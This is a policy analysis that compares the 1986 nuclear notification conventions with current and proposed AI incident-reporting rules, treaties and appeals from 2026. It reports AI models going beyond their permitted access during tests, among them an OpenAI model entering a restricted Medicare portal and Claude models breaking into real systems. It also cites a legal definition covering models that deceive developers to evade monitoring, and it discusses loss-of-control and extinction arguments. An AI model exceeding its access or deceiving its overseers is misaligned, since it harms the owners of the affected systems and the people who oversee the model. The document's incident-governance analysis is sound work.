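The parties have never amended either convention. Under the IAEA text, a majority of the parties can call a conference, and an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of all parties. The amendment enters into force once three States have consented, but only for those that accept it. *Cherobyl* (sic), an American law journal note, recommended extending the Notification Convention from accidents to all nuclear incidents. After Fukushima, the IAEA used its September 2011 action plan to ask the parties to consider proposals to amend the convention, but they adopted none. The term "radiological safety significance"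 remains undefined, and reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is still optional.

Practice has improved more than the law. Rautenbach and colleagues describe a manual, first published in 1989, for carrying out the conventions, and a network of national teams and equipment ready to send help since 2000. National authorities began meeting every two years in 2001. In May 2005 the IAEA and other organisations rehearsed a serious accident at the Cernavoda plant in Romania to test how they would exchange information and inform the public. Such exercises restored some of the regular testing that the drafters dropped in 1986, without needing a treaty to do so.

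The IAEA's emergency centre also handles more kinds of events than Article 1 covers. It responds to anything that may have radiological consequences, whatever the cause, and since 2005 its work has included malicious acts. In 1986 the Agency's main task in an accident was to pass on what the notifying State told it. After Fukushima, according to the IAEA (2022), it began doing more of its own analysis, including forecasts of how an emergency might develop. Independent analysis is valuable when the notifying State plays down the danger, but the Agency still needs to hear of the accident and get data.

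The largest legal gains came in a separate treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires its parties to have emergency plans for their power plants and to test them. Parties must also give neighbouring States the information they need for their own planning, and consult those that a proposed plant is likely to affect. In 1986, Iran had failed to get advance planning even mentioned. Eight years later, part of that planning became binding, at least for civil power plants.

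The 1994 convention relies on persuasion. Every three years each party reports on what it has done, and the others question it. Lawyers call this an "incentive convention" because it depends on a shared interest in safety rather than penalties. Pelzer regards the two 1986 conventions as its less developed precursors, since they set out a general framework and encouraged States to add to it among themselves, as a great many have done. Rautenbach and colleagues write that some commentators were wrong to expect little from the reviews. About three times as many delegates came to the second review meeting as to the first, and many States now publish their reports. By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined.

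## What is already written for AI incidents

The experts who drafted the Notification Convention took much of its technical content from existing guidelines. Negotiators working on AI incidents in December 2026 would also have plenty of existing text to draw on, some of it binding, but most of it covers what companies should report to a regulator. The only known agreement between rival governments to warn each other of AI incidents is a single sentence in its published form.

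### Europe's two reporting duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains two duties to report serious incidents. One applies to companies that provide general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these companies to report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Commission has published a form for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

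Article 55 doesn't define undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, fills the gap. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set four deadlines, counted from when a company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
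- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model);
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The company's reports cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective action.

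The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report incidents to the national authorities that supervise products on the market. This duty starts on 2 August 2026, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, and a postponement would leave Article 73 with little to apply to.

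Both duties define a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a harm on a list much like the code's (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper reports that industry has criticised many of the terms as vague or undefined, much as delegates in 1986 criticised "radiological safety significance".

A bigger difference is that the European definition generally requires harm to have happened, whereas the Notification Convention requires only a likely release. The European deadlines are also long for a warning. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident almost 68 hours after the explosion, which would have met every deadline in the code except the two-day one. These rules seem designed to help regulators learn from incidents and hold companies responsible, and they may do that well, but they would rarely give another country time to protect itself.

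Some information crosses borders under the Act. An American company has to report to the European Commission, so European officials could learn of an incident at a Californian developer before the US government does. But the Act doesn't oblige the Commission to warn any government outside the EU.

### California and the OECD

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

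A developer must report any of these to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Office may pass reports to the federal government, but the law has no procedure for informing other countries. The fourth kind of incident and the 24-hour rule come closest to the 1986 idea of warning people before harm occurs.

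The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. Its 29 criteria for describing an incident provide a shared vocabulary, but the framework does not require anyone to report and sets no deadline. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, the EU has sought to align its approach to Article 73 with the framework. China, India and Russia are not OECD members, so the framework has a narrower base than the 1985 guidelines, which Soviet and American experts wrote together.

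### The channel between Washington and Beijing

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, and neither defines an incident. The White House wrote of a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", while the Chinese version uses "AI incidents".

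In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel was for the two sides to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable, or what either side should do after an alert. Xi and Trump met again on 19 November. The official Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) said Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks, but it did not mention the channel.

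The governments may have agreed on more than they have published. Even so, no other country can borrow unpublished wording.

### What researchers have drafted

Several groups have tried to supply the missing details. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) concluded that no operational criteria existed for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination. It proposes a set that governments could share while each responds under its own law. A summary by Gomez and Machado, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, adds that a trigger works only if somebody has the data to see that an incident has met it. Gomez and Machado therefore want drafters to establish who holds which information at each stage of an incident, and they also want patterns of smaller incidents to count towards a trigger.

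*Incident reporting*, an undated proposal for the United States and China, reads more like a treaty. One trigger for a report is disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour. A government would then have 48 hours to send a short summary through existing secure contact points. The summary would describe the model, the nature of the failure, whether the developer had contained it, its impact and the planned follow-up. According to the proposal, reporting would probably be most feasible if it were voluntary, confidential and free of penalties.

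*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* also recommends a voluntary channel limited to technical information about incidents. The two sides would exchange routine messages between emergencies so that the channel works when they need it. The 1985 guidelines recommended similar tests. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the two countries' talks on military safety at sea as their model. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them.

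In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a full draft treaty that would cap the computing power used to train models and place large collections of AI chips under monitoring. This would require far more of governments than a duty to warn, so it is closer to the binding reactor standards that the IAEA's Board kept out of the experts' mandate in 1986.

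| Text | Status | Trigger | Deadline | Who reports to whom | What crosses a border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Article binding; code voluntary | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the code | Company to the AI Office | Reports from foreign companies to Brussels |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Binding, though the Commission has proposed a delay | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | Company to a national authority, which informs the Commission | Reports within the EU |
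| California's SB 53 | Binding | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Developer to the state | Nothing required |
| OECD framework | Voluntary | None | None | No fixed route | A shared format |
| US-China channel | Agreed in principle | "Serious" incidents, undefined | None published | Government to government | Alerts |
| *Incident reporting* | Proposal | Includes disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour | 48 hours | Government to government | A short summary |

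None of these texts has quite the standing of the nuclear guidelines, which many of the countries at the 1986 meeting had helped to prepare. European and Californian legislators wrote the most detailed AI rules without China or most other countries, and no government backs the researchers' drafts. They may end up unused, like the IAEA's model agreements of 1967.

### The Notification Convention, element by element

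The next table lists EU rules as regional rather than international, because the EU can make them binding without a treaty like the 1986 conventions.

| Element | Notification Convention | Agreed AI wording? | Nearest AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered activities | A list of facilities and activities | Only national or regional | Models above 10²⁵ operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in California |
| Trigger | A likely release that may cross a border and matter there | Only national or regional, with no test for effects abroad | The EU's serious incident; California's four kinds |
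| Content of the notice | The list in Article 5 | Yes, but not binding | The OECD's 29 criteria; the EU's forms |
| Contact points | Continuously available, listed by the IAEA | Missing, apart from an agreement in principle | The US-China channel |
| Receiving body | The IAEA | Only national or regional | The AI Office; California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Confidentiality | Free use unless the sender objects | Only national or regional | California's exemption of reports from its public records law |
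| Voluntary clause | States "may notify" other accidents | Missing | Researchers' proposals for a voluntary channel |

The content of the notice is the part closest to ready, as it was in 1986. Negotiators could probably turn the OECD's criteria and the EU's forms into an acceptable list quite quickly. They would have to shorten it by cutting items such as the root cause analysis, which is no use in the first hours, when a neighbouring country mainly needs to know what is happening and how to block it.

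The EU's trigger for reporting AI incidents would be much harder to reuse in a treaty. It covers a single death linked to an AI system, but few foreign governments need an urgent message about one death. China would also not sign a treaty that defined incidents partly by breaches of European fundamental rights law.

Distance and wind largely determine whether a radioactive leak reaches another country, and most leaks never do. A model available online may have users in a hundred countries, so almost any serious failure "may" have effects abroad, and the condition would exclude very little. A better test might be whether other governments need to do something, such as patch a system or cut off access. Gomez and Machado propose a roughly similar test, with thresholds that identify incidents needing coordination across borders for containment, mitigation or a shared response.

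Confidentiality also matters more for some AI incidents. A detailed account of how a model broke into a power company's network could help somebody repeat the attack before other companies have fixed the same fault, whereas publishing the make-up of a radioactive cloud doesn't help anyone create another one. The open default of 1986 would therefore suit some AI incidents badly. The closed default of the 1985 guidelines might be a better starting point, perhaps with an expiry date for the restriction.

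### Military and unreleased models

A dispute over military AI would be the closest counterpart to the one over nuclear weapons. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI excludes national defence, so neither contains wording on military accidents that negotiators could reuse.

The leaders of the United States and China have discussed military AI without creating a duty to report accidents. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. In the less specific Chinese account of the meeting, Xi said only that AI should always remain under human control. Even the agreement Bessent described only restricts how armed forces use AI.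 The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and that work may matter more for accident reporting than the AI channel.

A 2024 article in Lawfare describes a hypothetical malfunction of an American autonomous system in the South China Sea. The US military would want to tell China's forces at once that the system's actions were unintended, because silence might lead to shooting. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971, for the same reason, to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. So when the United States refused in 1986 to promise the whole world notice of weapons accidents, it had already promised the Soviet Union notice of the most dangerous ones.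 Military AI might need the same split, with a firm duty to notify between powers that could end up fighting each other and a clause like Article 3 for everyone else.

A treaty limited to AI models on the market would miss accidents during training and testing, when developers know least about what a model will do. It would also usually miss a company's newest and most capable model, which has typically not been released yet. The nuclear drafters largely escaped this problem, because the warheads they left out were arguably less hazardous than the reactors they covered. The AI Act generally applies to models that a company places on the EU market, so it may not cover one used only in-house. California's law does not depend on release, so it is the better source of wording for a treaty that covers unreleased models.

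### An incident that no foreign instrument detects

Sweden detected the Chernobyl fallout with its own instruments and worked out roughly where it came from. An AI system also leaves traces in the access logs of the computers it enters, but somebody has to check those logs, and they may not show whose system it was or whether anyone meant it to be there.

An Australian case shows how long notification can take. On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reports that the model accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. The company told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, according to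 EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). That was 84 days after the event, whereas Sweden took two days to detect the fallout in 1986.

Probably none of the texts in the first table would have required anyone to tell Australia. Nobody died or was hurt, so most of California's definitions would not have applied. The European rules might not have covered a research model, and any report would have gone to Brussels. Australia is not part of the US-China channel. One can reasonably argue that an incident this minor doesn't belong in an international convention, but the same gaps would exist if the model had entered a hospital's control systems.

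Because AI incidents are hard to attribute, a notice would also serve to tell other governments that an incident was not an attack. Nobody in Stockholm thought that the fallout was a Soviet attack, but a government that finds a foreign AI system inside its electricity network may well suspect one. Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. A notice would help only if the other side believed it, and a government that had attacked would have good reason to call it an accident. So the notice would have to contain something the recipient could check, such as the addresses the system had used and the time its developer shut it down.

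An AI convention would therefore also need to give States the right to demand an answer from a State that has reported nothing, which the 1986 text does not do. The victim of an AI incident may often see the effects first and only be able to guess at the source, so a duty to answer such questions could matter as much as the duty to notify.

### Companies know first

A State can share only the information it has. This was a modest problem in 1986, because governments owned or licensed the reactors, and operators' emergency plans already specified when to alert the authorities. With AI, a private developer will often be the first to know about an incident, and its government may not find out unless a law requires the developer to report it.

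Even under a treaty duty to notify "forthwith", how soon other countries were warned would therefore depend on domestic law. Suppose a Californian developer discovers a critical safety incident that puts nobody in imminent danger. The developer has 15 days to tell the state, which may then tell the federal government, which may then tell another country. The United States could comply with the treaty and still give the warning more than two weeks after the discovery. Both the European code and the Californian law also count the deadline from when the company finds out, so a developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time. The European code partly corrects for this by requiring companies to look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports and databases.

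Governments can lose time too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on emails and texts, describes delays in Canberra over the same case. A contact point available at all hours, as Article 7 of the Notification Convention requires, might have shortened these later delays, though not the 84 days.

Unlike Soviet plant managers, however, companies can contact a foreign victim themselves. OpenAI dealt directly with Services Australia. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that the company later apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee. For an incident with one known victim, direct contact could be much quicker than going through two governments. It works less well when the developer doesn't know whom its model has affected, or when its own government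 considers the model secret.

### Nobody to receive the notice

No AI body has both a membership as broad as the IAEA's in 1986 and a staff like its Secretariat. The EU's AI Office has technical staff and legal powers but covers only the 27 member states. China is not a member of the OECD. The United Nations includes nearly every country, and in 2025 it created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI, but the panel's job is to write assessments, not to take urgent incident reports at any hour.

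Governments disagree on where such a body should sit. China's foreign ministry, asked whether talks with the United States were a sufficient framework for governing AI, replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a bilateral arrangement because these two countries lead the field, and because having fewer parties makes coordination easier and brings fewer competing agendas. That is a fair argument for starting with two countries, and it is probably right if speed is what matters. But a bilateral arrangement leaves countries in Australia's position dependent on whatever the two powers, or their companies, choose to tell them.

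The lack of a central body is a smaller obstacle to guidelines than to a convention. A group of governments could contact each other directly about AI incidents, as under the 1985 guidelines. They could keep a list of telephone numbers, use a one-page form and make a test call every few months.

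## Whether AI agreements should wait for a crisis

A contact list and a regular test call would cost governments almost nothing. Anything stronger might need a shock first, as the nuclear conventions did in 1986, and people who want binding AI agreements disagree about whether to count on one. Some would write treaty texts now and propose them after a serious accident. Others want governments to agree beforehand, because the first serious accident may leave nobody in a position to negotiate. Some people distrust anything governments sign in a panic. Others think Chernobyl is the wrong comparison, since the United States and China are competing to build the most powerful AI and may have good reasons to refuse limits on it.

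### Writing the texts in advance

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the London policy institute Chatham House, makes the fullest argument for preparing agreements now and adopting them later. Wilkinson and colleagues think binding agreement is nearly impossible at present. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to accept outside limits. China can't accept inspections that would give third parties access to confidential model weights. Most other countries care more about getting the technology than about restraining it. Better summits won't change these interests, but a crisis might, because it shortens the time for decisions and weakens vetoes.

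They don't hope for a crisis, and they don't think one would be enough. They argue that the outcome depends on whether people see the event as a shared emergency, somebody has the legitimate authority to act, institutions exist that can carry out decisions, and the incentives for reform last. The financial crisis of 2007–08 met most of these conditions and was followed by tougher capital rules for banks. All the major economies suffered at once, regulators understood how the failures spread, and central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed.

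For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want red lines agreed in advance and "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks, made up of modules that governments can use quickly. They would also give national AI safety institutes formal emergency powers and the money to use them. Chatham House also suggests tying particular protocols to particular red lines, such as threat reporting when somebody uses AI to design a biological weapon. Governments could then respond without waiting for a comprehensive treaty.

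The 1986 record supports much of this, especially the modules. The IAEA's Board got two conventions quickly by separating them from binding reactor standards, which would have taken years. But evidence from before the accident doesn't support Wilkinson and colleagues' claim that Chernobyl produced conventions that "Cold War tensions had previously blocked". The objections of 1985 were about liability, effort and domestic jurisdiction, and Soviet and American experts had worked on the notification guidelines together. The obstacle seems to have been closer to indifference, which a crisis can overcome much more easily than rivalry between great powers. Chernobyl is therefore weak evidence that a crisis would lead rival powers to agree on AI.

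Prepared AI texts may also go out of date. The 1985 list of what to report after a reactor accident was still valid in 1986 because reactors hadn't changed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a text for preventing the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), leaves most details to annexes and describes its numerical thresholds as guesses that need further study. This is probably the right approach, because drafters can settle duties and procedures years ahead and leave the numbers to a technical body, though someone would have to set that body up.

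Advocates may have very little time to explain what has happened. *The AI Safety community*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives them 48 to 72 hours before the leading media settle on how to describe an event, though the exact figure is hard to check. Governments had longer in 1986, since the Board didn't order the drafting until day 25.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's top authorities have called for the country to prepare for emergencies caused by AI. It also finds that China's emergency framework fits closely with the safety policies of frontier AI developers, under which a company tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release and plans its safeguards in advance. Officials on both sides might therefore recognise much of a prepared text, at least where it deals with testing and warning.

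### Agreeing before anything happens

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superintelligence would kill everyone, think waiting is a mistake. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, argues that once a hostile superintelligence exists, people have essentially already lost. Any AI disaster that serves as a warning will therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and governments may not connect it with the larger danger.

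People might also miss the moment when it becomes too late. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, another LessWrong essay, distinguishes extinction from the point of no return, which people could pass while feeling perfectly happy. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says that a useful warning must actually happen, come early enough for governments to react, and make a strong impression. It concludes that quite plausibly no event will produce an appropriate response.

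Anyone who accepts these premises should want an agreement now, even if the chances of reaching one are poor, because an agreement after the accident would be worthless. After Chernobyl, governments could still negotiate. For accidents of that kind, waiting means accepting the harm from the first one. The argument's weight therefore depends on how likely one thinks an unrecoverable accident is.

The best-known attempt to agree in advance is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which warns that people will find it increasingly difficult to meaningfully control AI in the coming years. More than 200 scientists and politicians had signed it by September 2025, according to *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* (Jackson, 2025). Its examples of red lines include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on using it for mass surveillance. Under the proposal, as described in Datamation's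 *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*, governments would define the red lines, scientists would develop standards that inspectors can verify, and global forums would endorse them by 2026. Negotiators may then produce a binding treaty.

Several experienced officials and lawyers joined the argument in September 2026. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, point out that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, think the technology companies' own warnings call for urgent legal work. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure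 AI*, writes that the roadmap already exists. On this view, governments have ideas and evidence, and a disaster would teach them little that they need to know.

Governments often know about a risk and still don't act. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) calls it a "harsh truth" that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and even that may not be enough. Climate change is a slow crisis, and action is still difficult even though scientists broadly agree about it. The 1981 American proposal on nuclear assistance failed in much the same way. Without a disaster to prompt them, states did agree on a treaty to protect nuclear material, but it took four years, which is a long time in AI.

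A better reason for acting early is that some measures only work if they start early. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours agreements that keep later options open, for example by discouraging secret AI projects. If the major powers began tracking the location of all AI chips now, a hidden data centre would become much less likely. Governments that waited for an accident would have to find the chips that companies had already sold. The 1986 conventions did not have this problem, because a State can start warning its neighbours at any time.

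### Treaties written in a hurry

Wilkinson and colleagues share some of the worry about haste. They warn that if governments wait for a crisis without preparing, the resulting system "may be badly designed and prone to failure". They also note that poorer countries had little influence over the banking rules written after 2008, though the crisis had hurt them too. The 1986 conventions had a milder version of this problem, since 51 of the IAEA's members sent no expert to the drafting. Speaking about AI at a UN summit in November 2026, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that small states often get no chance to share their perspective on rules that affect them, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

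A hasty agreement might also address the wrong problem. *Will there be warning shots?* describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies could reply that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and ask for freedom to rush ahead with better AI for defence against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, the companies could say that the model was too stupid to notice and that the answer is a smarter one.

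Shocks have made governments act faster before. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* notes that less than a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, the US Congress was putting billions of dollars into education. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled. Americans had more reason to see Sputnik as a rival's success than as a shared danger, since it wasn't an accident. But an AI accident could easily look like both a rival's success and a shared danger, particularly if the system that caused it was more capable than anyone had expected.

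In 1986 there was less risk of a treaty that addressed the wrong problem. The Soviet Union had not warned other countries, so the obvious remedy was a duty to notify them. The Notification Convention is limited, but it addresses that failure. After an AI accident, governments might spend months arguing over whether to blame the model, the company that trained it or the person who used it.

Mistakes in a treaty that limits AI could be hard to undo. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) asks how States would know when it was safe to relax such limits. A period without incidents is weak evidence that it is safe, because the limits may be what prevented them. Incidents are also hard to interpret, since it can be unclear whether the AI system or its user, owner or manufacturer was responsible. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also stage incidents.

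The 1986 conventions have the opposite problem, since the parties have never amended them to strengthen them. Drafters of an AI agreement could address both problems by setting an expiry date for numerical limits but not for duties to warn. A limit that was too strict would then lapse unless States renewed it, while the duties to warn, which most countries want, would remain.

### Rivalry and the arithmetic of racing

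Some researchers doubt that an accident would change much between rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) in which the winner takes nearly everything, and discusses the idea of a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. In this model, a disaster would hurt both sides regardless of who caused it. It therefore lowers the payoffs from going first and going second by the same amount, and cancels out when a State compares the two.

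For example, suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster whoever deploys first, and that a disaster would mean a loss of 100. Its expected loss is 10 either way. If an accident then convinces it that the loss would be 1,000, its expected loss rises to 100 in both cases, so it has no new reason to hold back.

The problem gets worse if the government trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose it puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent if it goes first and 20 per cent if the rival does. Before the accident, going first reduced its expected loss by 10. Afterwards, going first reduces it by 100, so the accident has given the government a stronger reason to race. The paper concludes that a warning shot would help only if it led States to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for harm or by requiring the winner to share its gains.

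This differs from 1986, when no government gained by having the first accident or lost by reporting one. But the comparison covers only two outcomes, one side going first or the other. If the rivals could reliably agree that neither would deploy, the same accident would raise the value of that agreement from 10 to 100 in the first example. The model therefore seems to be a better argument for verifying agreements than for not making them.

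*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries could accept a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest, and are becoming more likely to do so. It cites opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. These show that governments are worried, but signing the declaration required very little of them. Wolf (2026), in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, thinks a "technological disarmament pact" between the United States and China would make everyone feel more secure.

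*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a crisis might lead to an agreement. In one of its hypothetical futures, countries manage to shut down a dangerous AI system and delete every copy. Expecting worse to come, they agree to restrict the size of new training runs. Each side would still need to check that the other is complying, and inspectors would need methods that already work. Researchers can also prepare these methods beforehand.

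The arithmetic also applies only to limits on development, and a duty to warn other countries of an incident doesn't slow it. Such a duty is riskier than it was in 1986, because a report might reveal what a new model can do or where a company's security is weak, but a government could accept that risk and keep racing.

### The incidents and appeals of 2026

Events in the second half of 2026 partly test these arguments. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

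On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that public attention to the risk had surged.

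At the UN General Assembly's high-level week that month, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that one candidate for UN Secretary-General wanted governments to regulate AI much as they do nuclear weapons. On 23 September, the heads of leading AI companies asked the UN for regulation, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026).

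So governments had a scare, a great deal of attention and an industry that said it wanted rules. What they didn't have was a draft treaty to negotiate over. The texts in front of them were mostly appeals and declarations:

| Text | Date in 2026 | Who backed it | What it asks for | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, and the President of the European Commission | Mandatory testing, shared reporting of serious incidents, and a look at creating an international institution | Open appeal |
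| US-China channel | September | Both governments | Alerts about serious incidents | Agreement in principle |
| Paris Call | 9 November | 18 heads of State and government and 11 AI leaders | Common evaluation of frontier models, and warnings about serious incidents | Declaration |
| Amodei's proposals | November | Anthropic's chief executive | Legislation on outside testing and on the pace of development | Essay |
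| AI Risk Management Framework | 23 November | The UN Secretary-General | Shared safety measures, testing and independent oversight | Request to begin talks |

The September appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), came closest to treating the incidents as a crisis. It mentions AI systems that had recently gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and suggests an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene States when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The Finnish text lists 20 countries, while *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21. The Finnish list includes none of the five recognised nuclear-weapon States, among them the United States and China.

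The French president, Emmanuel Macron, organised the meeting that produced the Paris Call. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) describes "tangible and immediate results" on incident reporting as urgent, and *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that participants pledged to share warnings about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the call. The French safety group CeSIA objected that it lacks enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before they can sell in a market, which would add some enforcement.

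Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and giving government the power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His proposals are for legislation rather than a treaty, so they would not bind developers in other countries unless those governments adopted them too. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had made a related objection on 16 September, warning that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

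At the November summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, to develop it within a year, and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the framework needed independent oversight and that companies had to be accountable too, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to keep pressing governments to act.

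The US government's response was mixed. In September President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. Later that month Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Axios reported that David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

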